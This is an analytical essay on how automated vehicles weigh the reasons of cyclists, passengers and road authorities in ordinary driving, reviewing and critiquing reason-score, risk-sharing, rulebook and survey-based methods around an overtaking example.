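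Ordinary driving still deserves most of the attention, because an automated vehicle makes nearly all its choices there and those choices also distribute the risk of a crash. A car that passes cyclists with 80 centimetres to spare, when it could have left 150, saves its passenger time by putting the cyclists at greater risk of injury. No dilemma arises, but over enough trips somebody gets hurt. Crash dilemmas are most useful for checking principles that people have derived from low-stakes cases.

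### Conflicts of interest, of value and of fact

Behind the cyclist, people can disagree for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. One expert said that British law allows a driver to pass a cyclist who is travelling below 10 mph in such a place, while others assumed that overtaking was illegal. They had different rules in mind, and checking the law for that road would settle the matter. The experts also disagreed about whether it was safer to pass the cyclist or to hold up traffic. Suryana and colleagues describe this as the same reason supporting opposite behaviour in different contexts, but much of it is an empirical question that researchers could investigate without ranking stakeholders. They could count near misses, or ask cyclists whether they would rather have a car behind them for two minutes or beside them for three seconds.

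People can agree on the facts and still have conflicting interests. The passenger wants to arrive on time and the cyclist wants space, and each may understand the other's reasons. Sometimes a third option removes the conflict, for example if the car waits for a wider stretch of road before overtaking or the council builds a cycle path. Otherwise one of them has to give something up, and it matters who has more to lose and who agreed to the risk.

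Conflicts of value are disagreements about what should matter, and they can arise between people who have nothing personal at stake. One expert in the study judged the manoeuvre by its outcome, regardless of the law. Another defended obeying rules on principle, but was also among the six who wanted the car to overtake. One person can evidently hold both values without having decided how to weigh them against each other.

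An expert on social behaviour gave an example in which facts and values are hard to separate. Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road. In California, people might regard the same behaviour as improper or even immoral. Part of the difference is in what pedestrians will do next, which a car's software could learn from data, but data on how often pedestrians give way can't show whether they should have to.

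Some conflicts of value may have no single right answer. Kozlovski argues that reasons, once weighed against each other, do not always favour one option, and he calls this underdetermination. It differs from a tie, which any small advantage would break. If waiting behind the cyclist and passing her were exactly equal, saving the passenger ten more seconds would decide between them. In an underdetermined case, the ten seconds make no difference, because the reasons on each side are too different to measure on one scale. A car could then respond to every relevant reason and still have no best manoeuvre. Since it has to do something, somebody must choose a policy for it that the reasons alone don't determine, and it matters a good deal whether that is an engineer, the owner or a public authority.

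## Scoring a manoeuvre against each stakeholder's reasons

If the reasons alone don't determine what the car behind the cyclist should do, somebody has to choose a policy and express it as numbers that the car's software can use. In 2025, researchers at Delft published two algorithms that use reason scores, which rate from 0 to 1 how well a manoeuvre satisfies one stakeholder's reason. One algorithm monitors the scores while the car drives and triggers a new plan when any of them falls too low. The other uses them to rank possible paths. The researchers tested both in simulation, with a slow cyclist ahead and an oncoming lane that the car isn't supposed to enter.

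### Three scores and one threshold

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor to ordinary driving software. In that software, a planner searches for a path to the destination and a controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. At every time step, the supervisor calculates a score for each of three stakeholders. If any score is below 0.7, the planner must produce a new path.

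Each score stays at 1 until the car crosses some limit, and then decays exponentially:

- The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane. At *x* metres over the centre line, the score is e^(−*kx*).
- The cyclist wants safety and comfort, and her score is the product of the two. Safety is e^(−*k*(8 − *d*)) when the car is *d* metres away and *d* is less than 8. Comfort is e^(−*k*(*t* − 5)) once the car has spent more than 5 seconds in total within 8 metres of her.
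- The driver, meaning the occupant who wants to arrive, has a score of e^(−*k*(*t* − 10)) once the car has spent more than 10 seconds in total within 12 metres of the cyclist.

The constant *k* sets how fast each score decays and is 0.2 throughout. Since e^(−0.2 × 1.78) is about 0.7, every score falls to the threshold of 0.7 at 1.78 units past its limit, whether the units are metres or seconds.

| Score | Falls below 0.7 when the car | Another value |
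|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | is 1.78 m over the centre line | 0.82 at 1 m over |
| Cyclist's safety | is within 6.22 m of her | 0.37 at 3 m |
| Cyclist's comfort | has spent 6.78 s within 8 m | 0.37 after 10 s |
| Driver | has spent 11.78 s within 12 m | 0.14 after 20 s |

The cyclist's overall score is the product of two parts, so it can fall below 0.7 while both parts are still above 0.7. A car that is 7 metres away and has been close for 6 seconds scores 0.82 on each part, but only 0.67 overall.

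Using the same *k* for everything weighs the stakeholders' reasons against each other in a way that nobody seems to have argued for. Driving 1 metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score by 0.18, exactly as much as an eleventh second behind the cyclist lowers the driver's. The policymaker's score also stays high when the car is far over the line. A typical car is about 1.8 metres wide, so practically all of it can be in the oncoming lane before the score drops to 0.7. The score is the same whether that lane is empty or a lorry is coming, and only the separate collision avoidance would respond to the lorry.

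The safety formula above corrects a sign error in the supervisor paper, which prints *d* − 8 instead of 8 − *d*. As printed, the formula would give a car 2 metres from the cyclist a score of 3.3 on a scale that ends at 1, and a higher score if it moved closer. This is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that scores fell during the close pass. The paper on the path-ranking algorithm has the right sign. Suryana's dissertation reprints both versions, with the reversed sign in chapter 3 and the correct one in chapter 4.

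### What the supervisor did

Without the supervisor, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. It repeatedly braked when it came too close and sped up when the gap widened. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's fluctuated and declined, and the driver's fell almost to 0.

With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds and then overtook, reaching the goal in 18. Suryana and colleagues report that the driver's score triggered the new plan at 11.5 seconds, but the earliest time their formula allows is 11.78 seconds, even if the car had been within 12 metres of the cyclist from the start. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result. All three scores were back at 1 once the car had returned to its lane.

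The supervisor detects that somebody is dissatisfied but doesn't work out what would be better. The planner normally gives the forbidden lane a high penalty, much as it does an obstacle. After a trigger, it can temporarily lower that penalty and search the lane too. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between stakeholders, and they leave the choice between alternatives to later work. In the simulation, the driver's impatience was enough to make the car cross the line. Under the principles that the same group later derived from its expert interviews, the occupant's convenience would not be a sufficient reason.

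The formulas of Suryana and colleagues also have two consequences that the simulation doesn't show. They require every score to stay at or above its threshold at every moment. But a car can't overtake a cyclist on an ordinary two-lane road and stay more than 6 metres away from her, so every pass violates the requirement. If applied strictly, the rule would trigger another new plan while the car was alongside her.

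The other consequence is that a car could score 1 with all three stakeholders without overtaking at all. The driver's score counts only the time spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, so staying 13 metres behind her for the whole journey wouldn't lower it, although the car's occupant would arrive just as late as before. Time spent following closely is therefore a poor measure of delay. Still, dropping back would deal with one of the experts' arguments for overtaking, the cyclist's discomfort at being followed closely, without breaking any rule.

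### Where the limits come from

Suryana and colleagues say they based the limits on empirical studies of cyclists and drivers. One of these, *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* (Oskina, Farah and colleagues, 2023), describes a field test with 25 cyclists, aged about 25, on a closed street in Delft. On each ride, a car either only followed the cyclist or followed for 20 seconds and then overtook with a gap of 1.5 or 3.5 metres. A person always drove the car, but before some rides the researchers told the cyclist that it was driving itself.

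The test supports the general shape of the cyclist's score. A small passing gap increased both the risk cyclists reported and the risk the researchers calculated from the recorded movements. The longer the interaction lasted, the faster people cycled and the closer they rode to the kerb. But the car always followed at 3 metres, so the test can't show that discomfort begins at 8 metres.

The time limits are also uncertain. *CARE Drive*, a 2026 paper from the same group, cites the same field test for a cyclist's limit of 10 seconds instead of 5, and it uses 15 seconds for the driver instead of 10. With those numbers, the driver's score could not have triggered a new plan before 16.78 seconds. The threshold of 0.7 matters less, since the driver's score would trigger a new plan after 13.5 seconds at a threshold of 0.5 and after 10.5 seconds at 0.9. Suryana and colleagues note that a low threshold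 prolongs the misalignment, while a high one makes the car replan too often. They suggest learning the values from human data.

### Ranking four paths

The supervisor can show that the current path is unsatisfactory, but choosing another requires a way to compare paths. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, proposed a single score for each path *T*:

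*S*(*T*) = *B*(*w*) × Σ *wᵢFᵢ*(*T*)

*Fᵢ* is the average of stakeholder *i*'s reason score over the time steps of the path. The weight *wᵢ* is that stakeholder's share of the influence, and the weights add up to 1. *B* is a balance function intended to discourage leaving a stakeholder out. The car takes the path with the highest *S*. The full formula lets each stakeholder have several reasons, each with its own weight, but in the test each stakeholder had only one reason.

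In the simulated scene, the cyclist travels at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit, 3.5-metre lanes and no oncoming traffic. The planner generates four paths, and the last column gives the priorities under which each one ranks first.

| Path | What the car does | Wins when the weights favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtakes with a small gap | The driver, or nobody in particular |
| 2 | Overtakes with a medium gap | – |
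| 3 | Overtakes with a large gap, far into the other lane | The cyclist |
| 4 | Stays behind | The policymaker |

Under equal weights, the closest pass scores highest and staying behind lowest. Suryana and colleagues conclude that, in this context, overtaking with minimal clearance satisfies the tracking requirement across the three stakeholders better than staying behind. This is surprising for a method that gives the cyclist a third of the weight, especially since the field test cited for her score found that small gaps increase the risk to cyclists.

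### Why the closest pass wins

Staying behind ranks last because two of the three scores decay while the car follows closely. After 20 seconds at a distance of 6 metres, the policymaker's score is still 1, but the driver's is 0.14 and the cyclist's is 0.03. Overtaking ends the decay, and all three scores return to 1 once the car is more than 12 metres past the cyclist and back in its lane. Paths that get there quickly therefore tend to have higher average scores.

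A small gap beats a large one because of how the cyclist's safety score is calculated. The score uses the same 8-metre limit for a car behind her and a car beside her, and falls exponentially as the car moves inside that limit. The steepest fall therefore comes first, from 1 at 8 metres to 0.82 at 7 metres, where the car poses little danger. The score hardly changes at the distances at which cars pass cyclists. It is 0.30 at 2 metres, 0.25 at 1 metre and still 0.20 when the car touches her.

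Suppose that a gap of 1 metre brings the side of the car to the centre line, and that each further metre of gap takes it a metre over. The table gives the scores when the car is alongside. It leaves out the driver, whose score hardly depends on the gap.

| Gap | Policymaker | Cyclist | Sum, equal weights | Sum, cyclist counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
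| 2 m | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| 3 m | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 1.77 |

Widening the gap from 1 metre to 2 metres raises the cyclist's score by 0.05 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.18. The wider gap therefore improves the overall score only if the cyclist has at least roughly three times the policymaker's weight. Austrian law has required drivers to leave 2 metres outside towns since 2023, so the 1-metre pass would be illegal there.

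The last column also shows why the medium gap never scores highest outright. Both scores are convex curves, flattening out as they fall, and a sum of such curves is highest at one end of the range. The car therefore either keeps as close to its own lane as it can or goes as far over as it can, rather than taking the compromise that many people would probably choose.

Other features of the formula reduce the effect of the gap further. The cyclist's safety is multiplied by her comfort, which falls the longer the car stays close behind her. After 10 seconds, the extra metre is worth only 0.02. Averaging over the path has a similar effect, because one second alongside is a small part of a 20-second manoeuvre. In his dissertation, Suryana notes that a designer could replace the average with another way of combining the time steps. Using the worst moment instead would prevent a long, calm approach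 from offsetting a dangerous second, but the extra metre would still add only 0.05 to the cyclist's score at that moment. Her score also leaves out the speed of the passing car, although Oskina and colleagues cite several studies in which speed affected how much risk cyclists felt.

Suryana and colleagues mention that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance with the law as all-or-nothing. Their policymaker's score is gradual instead, and this greatly affects the cyclist. If the penalty for crossing the line were the same however far the car went over it, then among paths that cross it for the same length of time, the one that left the cyclist the most room would score best. The gradual penalty seems more lenient, but it rewards the car for passing close to her because it grows as the car moves further over the line.

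A designer could fix much of this by giving the passing gap its own limit, say 2 metres, and a steeper decay. That would very likely reverse the order of the three overtaking paths without changing the weights. The ranking under equal weights therefore mostly reflects the choice of 8 metres and 0.2, and is little help in judging what a fair balance between the three people would be.

### What the balance function can and can't do

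Suryana and colleagues introduced the balance function because, in their view, a vehicle that structurally ignores a relevant person's reasons is not under meaningful human control. It compares the actual weights with an ideal set, normally equal ones. For three stakeholders it is:

*B* = (1 − √(⅓ Σ(*wᵢ* − ⅓)²) / √(Σ(⅓)²)) × min(3*wᵢ*)

The first factor shrinks as the weights become less equal. The smallest weight determines the second factor, which is 0 if any stakeholder's weight is 0.

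This formula doesn't depend on the path, so for a given set of weights, *B* is the same for all four paths. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Suppose a manufacturer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between the driver and the policymaker. *B* is then about 0.02, so every path's score shrinks to about a fiftieth. The car still takes the path it would have taken without *B*, and the cyclist's reasons have almost no influence on the choice. *B* changes the outcome only when a weight is exactly 0, and then every path scores 0 and the algorithm can't choose between them.

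Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict compliance with the law may have to update the balance function as well as the weights. But changing the ideal weights only changes the multiplier shared by every path's score, so it would not alter which path is chosen.

An authority could use *B* to check a manufacturer's weights before the car is driven, for example by rejecting any set for which *B* is below 0.8. But a higher *B* doesn't necessarily mean more room for the cyclist, since equal weights score a perfect 1 and produce the closest pass. Giving the cyclist 0.6 and the others 0.2 each also results in the same low *B* as giving the driver 0.6, although most of the experts the group interviewed ranked the cyclist's intentions first.

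That low value is in doubt. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper gives *B* as 0.487, but the printed formula gives (1 − 0.189/0.577) × 0.6, or about 0.40. The researchers probably left out the division by 0.577, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 is 0.487. Chapter 4 of the dissertation repeats the formula and the figure. The mistake doesn't affect which path wins, for the same reason that *B* doesn't.

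### How sensitive the choice is to the weights

Suryana and colleagues tried all possible combinations of weights and found that small shifts can change the winning path abruptly. In the abstract of the final version, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), they describe everyday ethical decisions in automated driving as "highly sensitive" to the weights.

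With only four paths to choose from, there must be points where a small change in the weights switches the car abruptly from one path to another. This matters if reasonable people would choose weights on different sides of such a point, and here they clearly might. Putting the law first keeps the car behind the cyclist, putting the cyclist first produces a wide pass, and treating everybody equally produces a narrow one. Suryana and colleagues don't recommend any weights. They list the equal weighting as a limitation, and call for principled methods of setting weights and for research on whether they should change with the situation.

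Even with better weights, a weighted sum allows a large enough gain for one stakeholder to make up for a loss to another, so some amount of saved time will always justify some amount of danger. The interviewed experts, however, treated safety as non-negotiable. The planner excludes collisions before scoring begins, but it can still trade any danger short of a collision for other gains.

### Giving the reasons to a language model

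In *CARE Drive*, the Delft group tested the cyclist case without explicit weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions an image of the road, some facts about the situation and a choice between overtaking and staying behind. In some runs, the prompt also included the 13 kinds of reason from the expert interviews and an instruction to always put avoiding physical harm first. They left out newer models because of cost and access.

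No model overtook without being given the reasons. When given them, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also prompted to reason step by step. The reasons clearly changed the decisions, which is some evidence of tracking. It is weaker evidence that the decisions were good, because the researchers treated overtaking as the experts' answer and selected the model and prompt that produced it most reliably.

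They then added an oncoming vehicle and varied the circumstances. In a statistical model fitted to the results, the chance of overtaking rises from 12% when a collision with the oncoming vehicle is 1.7 seconds away to 74% when it is 8.5 seconds away, which is sensible. A car waiting behind also made overtaking more likely, but a passenger in a hurry made it less likely, which surprised the researchers. The time already spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect, although both scoring algorithms depend heavily on it.

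Asking for an explanation of only a few sentences almost eliminated overtaking. With the oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, the selected prompt led to overtaking in 93% of runs when the explanation could be any length and in none when it had to be short. The length of an explanation gives no one on the road a reason for or against overtaking, so a decision that depends on it so strongly is only partly tracking human reasons. This dependence would be hard to discover without hundreds of trials, whereas the flaws in the scoring formulas can be found with simple arithmetic.

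### What an approval authority could learn from the scores

Suryana and colleagues say this transparency is a main advantage of their method. Developers can check whether the chosen path fits the priorities they intended, and outsiders can work backwards from a path to the weights that could have produced it. They suggest that authorities could use the method during type approval, the official check before a vehicle type is sold, to assess whether planned behaviour meets ethical expectations without seeing the manufacturer's source code.

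Checking a path against declared weights seems feasible and useful. If a manufacturer declared that its car gives the cyclist half the influence, an authority could calculate the scores and ask why the car passed her at 80 centimetres. The authority would need the candidate paths as well as the chosen one, and the result would depend on which candidates the manufacturer's planner had produced. For example, none of the four paths in the test stays more than 12 metres behind the cyclist. A path that did would get the maximum score from all three stakeholders, and would beat the winning path under any weights that include all of them.

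Working backwards from the manoeuvre to the weights is much less informative. The narrow pass scores highest both when the driver has most of the weight and when all three stakeholders have equal weight, so an authority that observed it could not tell whether the manufacturer had favoured its customer or tried to treat everyone equally. The authority would also have to know the limits and decay rates, which affect the outcome at least as much as the weights do.

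The evidence so far comes from a single simulated scene with one car, one cyclist and an empty oncoming lane. The cyclist moves at walking pace, which makes overtaking unusually quick. At 30 km/h, a car needs about 3.5 seconds to get from 12 metres behind her to 12 metres ahead. If she rode at 13 km/h, the average assumed in *CARE Drive*, it would need about 5. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested dense traffic or negotiation between several road users, and that their formulas may not represent what people care about. They recommend studying whether people feel that a car is tracking their reasons, and cyclists have not yet reported whether a pass that scores 0.30 feels better than one that scores 0.25.

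## Risk limits, ranked rules and other ways to settle conflicts

The Delft weighted score lets a large enough gain for one person make up for a loss to another. Other ways of combining people's reasons don't, and they can lead to a different manoeuvre even if everyone agrees on how well each one suits each person. The scores below are invented. The cyclist wants room and would rather not have the car pass at all. The passenger wants to arrive but feels uneasy when the car squeezes past someone. The road authority wants the car to keep to its lane and traffic to keep moving.

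| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Road authority | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely, within the lane | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **2.0** | 0.2 |
| Pass widely, over the line | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | **0.4** |
| Stay behind | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Adding the scores with equal weights leads to the close pass. A worst-off rule, which selects the manoeuvre whose lowest score is highest, leads to the wide pass. Ranking the cyclist's score first keeps the car behind her, and the other scores would matter only if two manoeuvres suited her equally well. Choosing between these rules, like setting the weights, is a decision about values.

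### Sharing out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, combines several such rules in one planner. The planner compares paths by the risk they impose on each road user, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected injury on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate depends on speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether a vehicle body surrounds the person. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

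The planner first sorts the possible paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if every alternative is at least as bad. Among the paths at the best available level, the car takes the one with the lowest cost. That cost normally covers risk, comfort and progress, but if no valid path exists, only risk counts. The risk part is:

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

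- *J*<sub>B</sub>, the Bayes principle, is the average risk across all road users.
- *J*<sub>E</sub>, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- *J*<sub>M</sub>, the maximin principle, depends on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- *J*<sub>R</sub>, the responsibility principle, is a discount on the risk to people who created the danger, for example by running a red light.

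Each principle gives strange results when used alone. Suppose one path gives Ana a 50% chance of the worst possible injury and spares Ben, while another gives each of them a 50% chance of an injury of severity 0.6, where the worst possible is 1. The total risk is 0.5 on the first path and 0.6 on the second, so the Bayes principle favours the first path, where Ana bears all the risk. The equality principle favours the second path, but it would also favour certain disaster for both over a slight risk to one.

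Before any of these principles apply, the risk limit can determine whether a car overtakes a cyclist. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind them however much time passing would save.

The responsibility discount formula, as originally published, divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. In a scene with two people, a discount rate above one half could therefore make a path score better because it puts the offender in more danger. Geisslinger later fixed this by dividing the discount as well.

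### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't respond to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The car faced about the same risk as under the selfish planner, and other road users faced less, especially the vulnerable ones.

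Geisslinger later replaced the equal weights with averages from an online survey in which 247 people chose between ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst injury and 11.7% for equality. He then reran the 2,000 scenarios, also testing each principle separately, and added up the injuries from the simulated crashes. In this table, the others include vulnerable road users.

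| What the planner minimised | In the car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible injury only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Risk to its own car only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk at all | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

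Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users while slightly increasing harm to the people in the car. But minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable people and slightly better overall, so the other two principles added little. Considering only the worst injury did badly, even for the people it might seem designed to protect, because it ignores how likely an injury is. There were few crashes, so small differences such as 1.50 against 1.58 mean very little.

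The risk limit affected total harm more than the mix of principles did. Adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶, total harm was higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulated traffic, which doesn't react when a car slows down or stops.

### Critics and a second perspective

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. This summary of the objection comes from *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026).

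The planner can handle opposing principles because its weights trade them off, but none of the principles determines what the weights should be. The survey is a weak basis for choosing them, because the answers varied widely and most respondents were young German men. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise and not a consensus. The complaint about context is harder to answer. The maximin principle comes from John Rawls, who proposed giving priority to the worst-off when designing the basic institutions of a society. Those institutions shape whole lives, so applying the same priority to a manoeuvre lasting a few seconds requires a further argument.

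Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may detect enough room to cut in, but the other driver, who hasn't seen it, faces a risk that the car's estimate leaves out. Injuries can also be unequal, as in a collision between a car and a bicycle.

Their planner therefore estimates each risk twice, once from the car's position and once from the other road user's, taking into account how well that person can predict what the car will do. They simulated 683 scenarios at a junction, at a merge and on an American highway. When the car minimised the average of the two estimates instead of only its own risk, its own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only the others did worst overall,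 because it exposed itself to a lot of danger without making them much safer.

With this approach, the car still merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, and the other vehicles never reacted. On a real road, the car would have to estimate what a cyclist has noticed. The average of the two estimates is another weighted sum, so somebody has to justify the weights.

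### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Andrea Censi and colleagues at the automated driving company nuTonomy, proposes an alternative to weights called a rulebook, which is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it, such as metres over the line or seconds of delay. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some rule of higher priority. When safety has priority over comfort, greater comfort therefore cannot make up for a worse breach of safety.

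Suppose a car's rules, ranked from most to least important, are to hit nobody, to leave a cyclist 1.5 metres, to stay in lane and to avoid delay. Passing a cyclist at 1 metre breaks the second rule, leaving the lane to give more room breaks the third, and staying behind breaks only the fourth. The car therefore stays behind, whether the delay is ten seconds or ten minutes.

That last feature is also the main objection to ranked rules. A trivial breach of a high rule outweighs any loss lower down, so a car might wait for hours behind a broken-down van because passing it would mean crossing a solid line by 10 centimetres. Defenders can reply that a rule may include a tolerance, so that small breaches don't count. For example, suppose any score of 0.5 or more in the table of invented scores satisfies the cyclist. The wide pass and staying behind then tie on her rule, and if the passenger comes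 next in the ranking, the car makes the wide pass.

This reply works, but it moves much of the moral decision from the order of the rules to the tolerances. The Munich planner depends on its risk limit in a similar way. It in effect follows a short ranked list, applying the limit first and then using the weighted costs to choose among the remaining paths.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, such as those for a smooth ride and low energy use. Leaving them unranked is more honest than inventing a priority, and it fits Kozlovski's point that reasons sometimes don't determine a best option. But the car still has to act, so its software needs a way to choose among the paths the rulebook leaves open.

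In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Bassam Helou and colleagues tested whether people's judgements fit such a ranking. They collected 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two drives they preferred. They then compared a rulebook, written by hand without looking at the answers, with models trained on the answers. All of them used the same 14 driving rules, which were enough to predict most of the preferences. The rulebook was only somewhat less accurate than the trained models, and it was easy to interpret.

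This is decent evidence that a ranking can approximate what observers like, but not that people think in rankings. The trained models also fitted the answers, and they included logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum. The observers also had nothing at stake, and a cyclist might rank passing distance higher than someone comparing two drives on a screen would.

### Building a goal function from people's ratings

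Researchers at Utrecht University and TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, want to build the public's moral views into the sum itself. They call their framework augmented utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarianism judges an action only by its consequences, while this version also counts features of the action, such as whether it is legal, and of the agent. The car would choose the manoeuvre with the highest value of a goal function:

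*U*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢuᵢ*(*Aᵢ*(*x*))

Here *x* is a state of the world, *Aᵢ* is a moral attribute such as physical harm, *uᵢ* converts the amount of that attribute into a value, and *wᵢ* is the attribute's weight. The public would help choose the attributes, and later feedback could change them.

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, tested a way to find the attributes. They showed 100 people pairs of traffic scenarios, one with lives at risk and one from ordinary driving, and asked them to rate each attribute's relevance from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These are some of the average ratings.

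| Attribute | Lives at risk | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Moral responsibility of the person at risk | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The ratings for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car differed clearly between ordinary driving and scenarios with lives at risk. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may have to change with the danger. For example, an empty car might be able to avoid a scrape only by crossing a solid line. If the car used the ratings directly as weights, and the scrape and the offence were equally serious, it would cross the line under the ratings for ordinary driving, where damage outweighs legality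 by 3.80 to 3.07. Under the ratings for scenarios with lives at risk, it would accept the scrape, because legality outweighs damage by 2.42 to 2.01.

However, a relevance rating isn't really a weight. Someone who rates physical harm 4 and arrival time 2 hasn't said that harm matters twice as much, or how many minutes saved would justify a slightly closer pass, and the study didn't ask for such trade-offs. The participants were all aged 18 to 34 and recruited on campus. Only about half thought the list of attributes was complete, and the researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency based on participants' suggestions.

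A deeper objection is that people can agree on something unjust. If most people had wanted cars to favour lawyers over cashiers, social status would have counted as highly relevant under a method that follows public opinion. Gros and colleagues answer that their framework describes moral views without endorsing them, and that legislators must decide which attributes a car may use. This protects against prejudice, but it makes the ratings advice for legislators rather than a way to settle the conflict.

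Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, note that many people choose to treat everyone "equally" when a survey offers that option, but argue that this answer is ambiguous. It could mean equal risk, an equal chance in a lottery or ignoring who somebody is, and each would need a different formula. The low rating for lotteries in the Dutch study counts against only the lottery reading.

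### Finding conflicts before the car is on the road

Some conflicts disappear if designers notice them early enough. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, define a conflict as a situation in which, given what the car believes, no available course of action clearly serves its goals better than the others. The values that the car should respect count among those goals. They propose that developers look for such situations in five steps:

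1. Make cautious first assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. Model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it.
3. Search the model for situations in which these produce a conflict.
4. Show the situations to stakeholders, for example as simulations.
5. Correct the model and repeat until it reflects what they care about.

Suppose cyclists feel intimidated by cars that pass them legally. The search would find such manoeuvres, and cyclists who watched them under different conditions might object to splashing water or noise as well as to the car's distance. The developers could then give the car sensors that detect discomfort, disable close passes, or accept longer journeys. Any of these might remove the conflict without a formula for weighing the cyclist's interests against the passenger's.

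For conflicts that remain, Rakow and colleagues propose limits on what the car may decide alone. In their motorway example, the car may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic on its own, because nobody has ranked these goals. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer, and the car must ask the driver if it becomes 85% confident that it will exceed this limit. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a short account of the same work, explains that some values have a fixed order, such as safety before comfort, while the order of others depends on the trip. For example, a passenger on the way to an important meeting may care more about punctuality than about fuel.

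This proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment, and it is most useful when there is time to ask somebody. In AIhub's opening example, a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to choose between the oncoming lane, the barrier and the dog. No passenger could answer a question in that time. Rakow and colleagues provide for a fallback manoeuvre if no answer arrives, but someone still has to choose that manoeuvre in advance, and so decide whose interests come first.

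They also admit that they can't yet say how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest, among other things, a quota, such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance driven. But a car could meet a quota by putting the value first only where that requires no sacrifice. For example, it could meet a similar quota for cyclists' comfort on roads with wide lanes without making cyclists in narrow lanes any more comfortable.

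### Settings chosen by the owner

If people can't agree on a single rule, perhaps each owner should choose one. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor described an "ethical knob" that would let the occupant set how far the car favours its own passengers over others. Geisslinger and colleagues also call user choice an important requirement, though they want society to agree on the settings.

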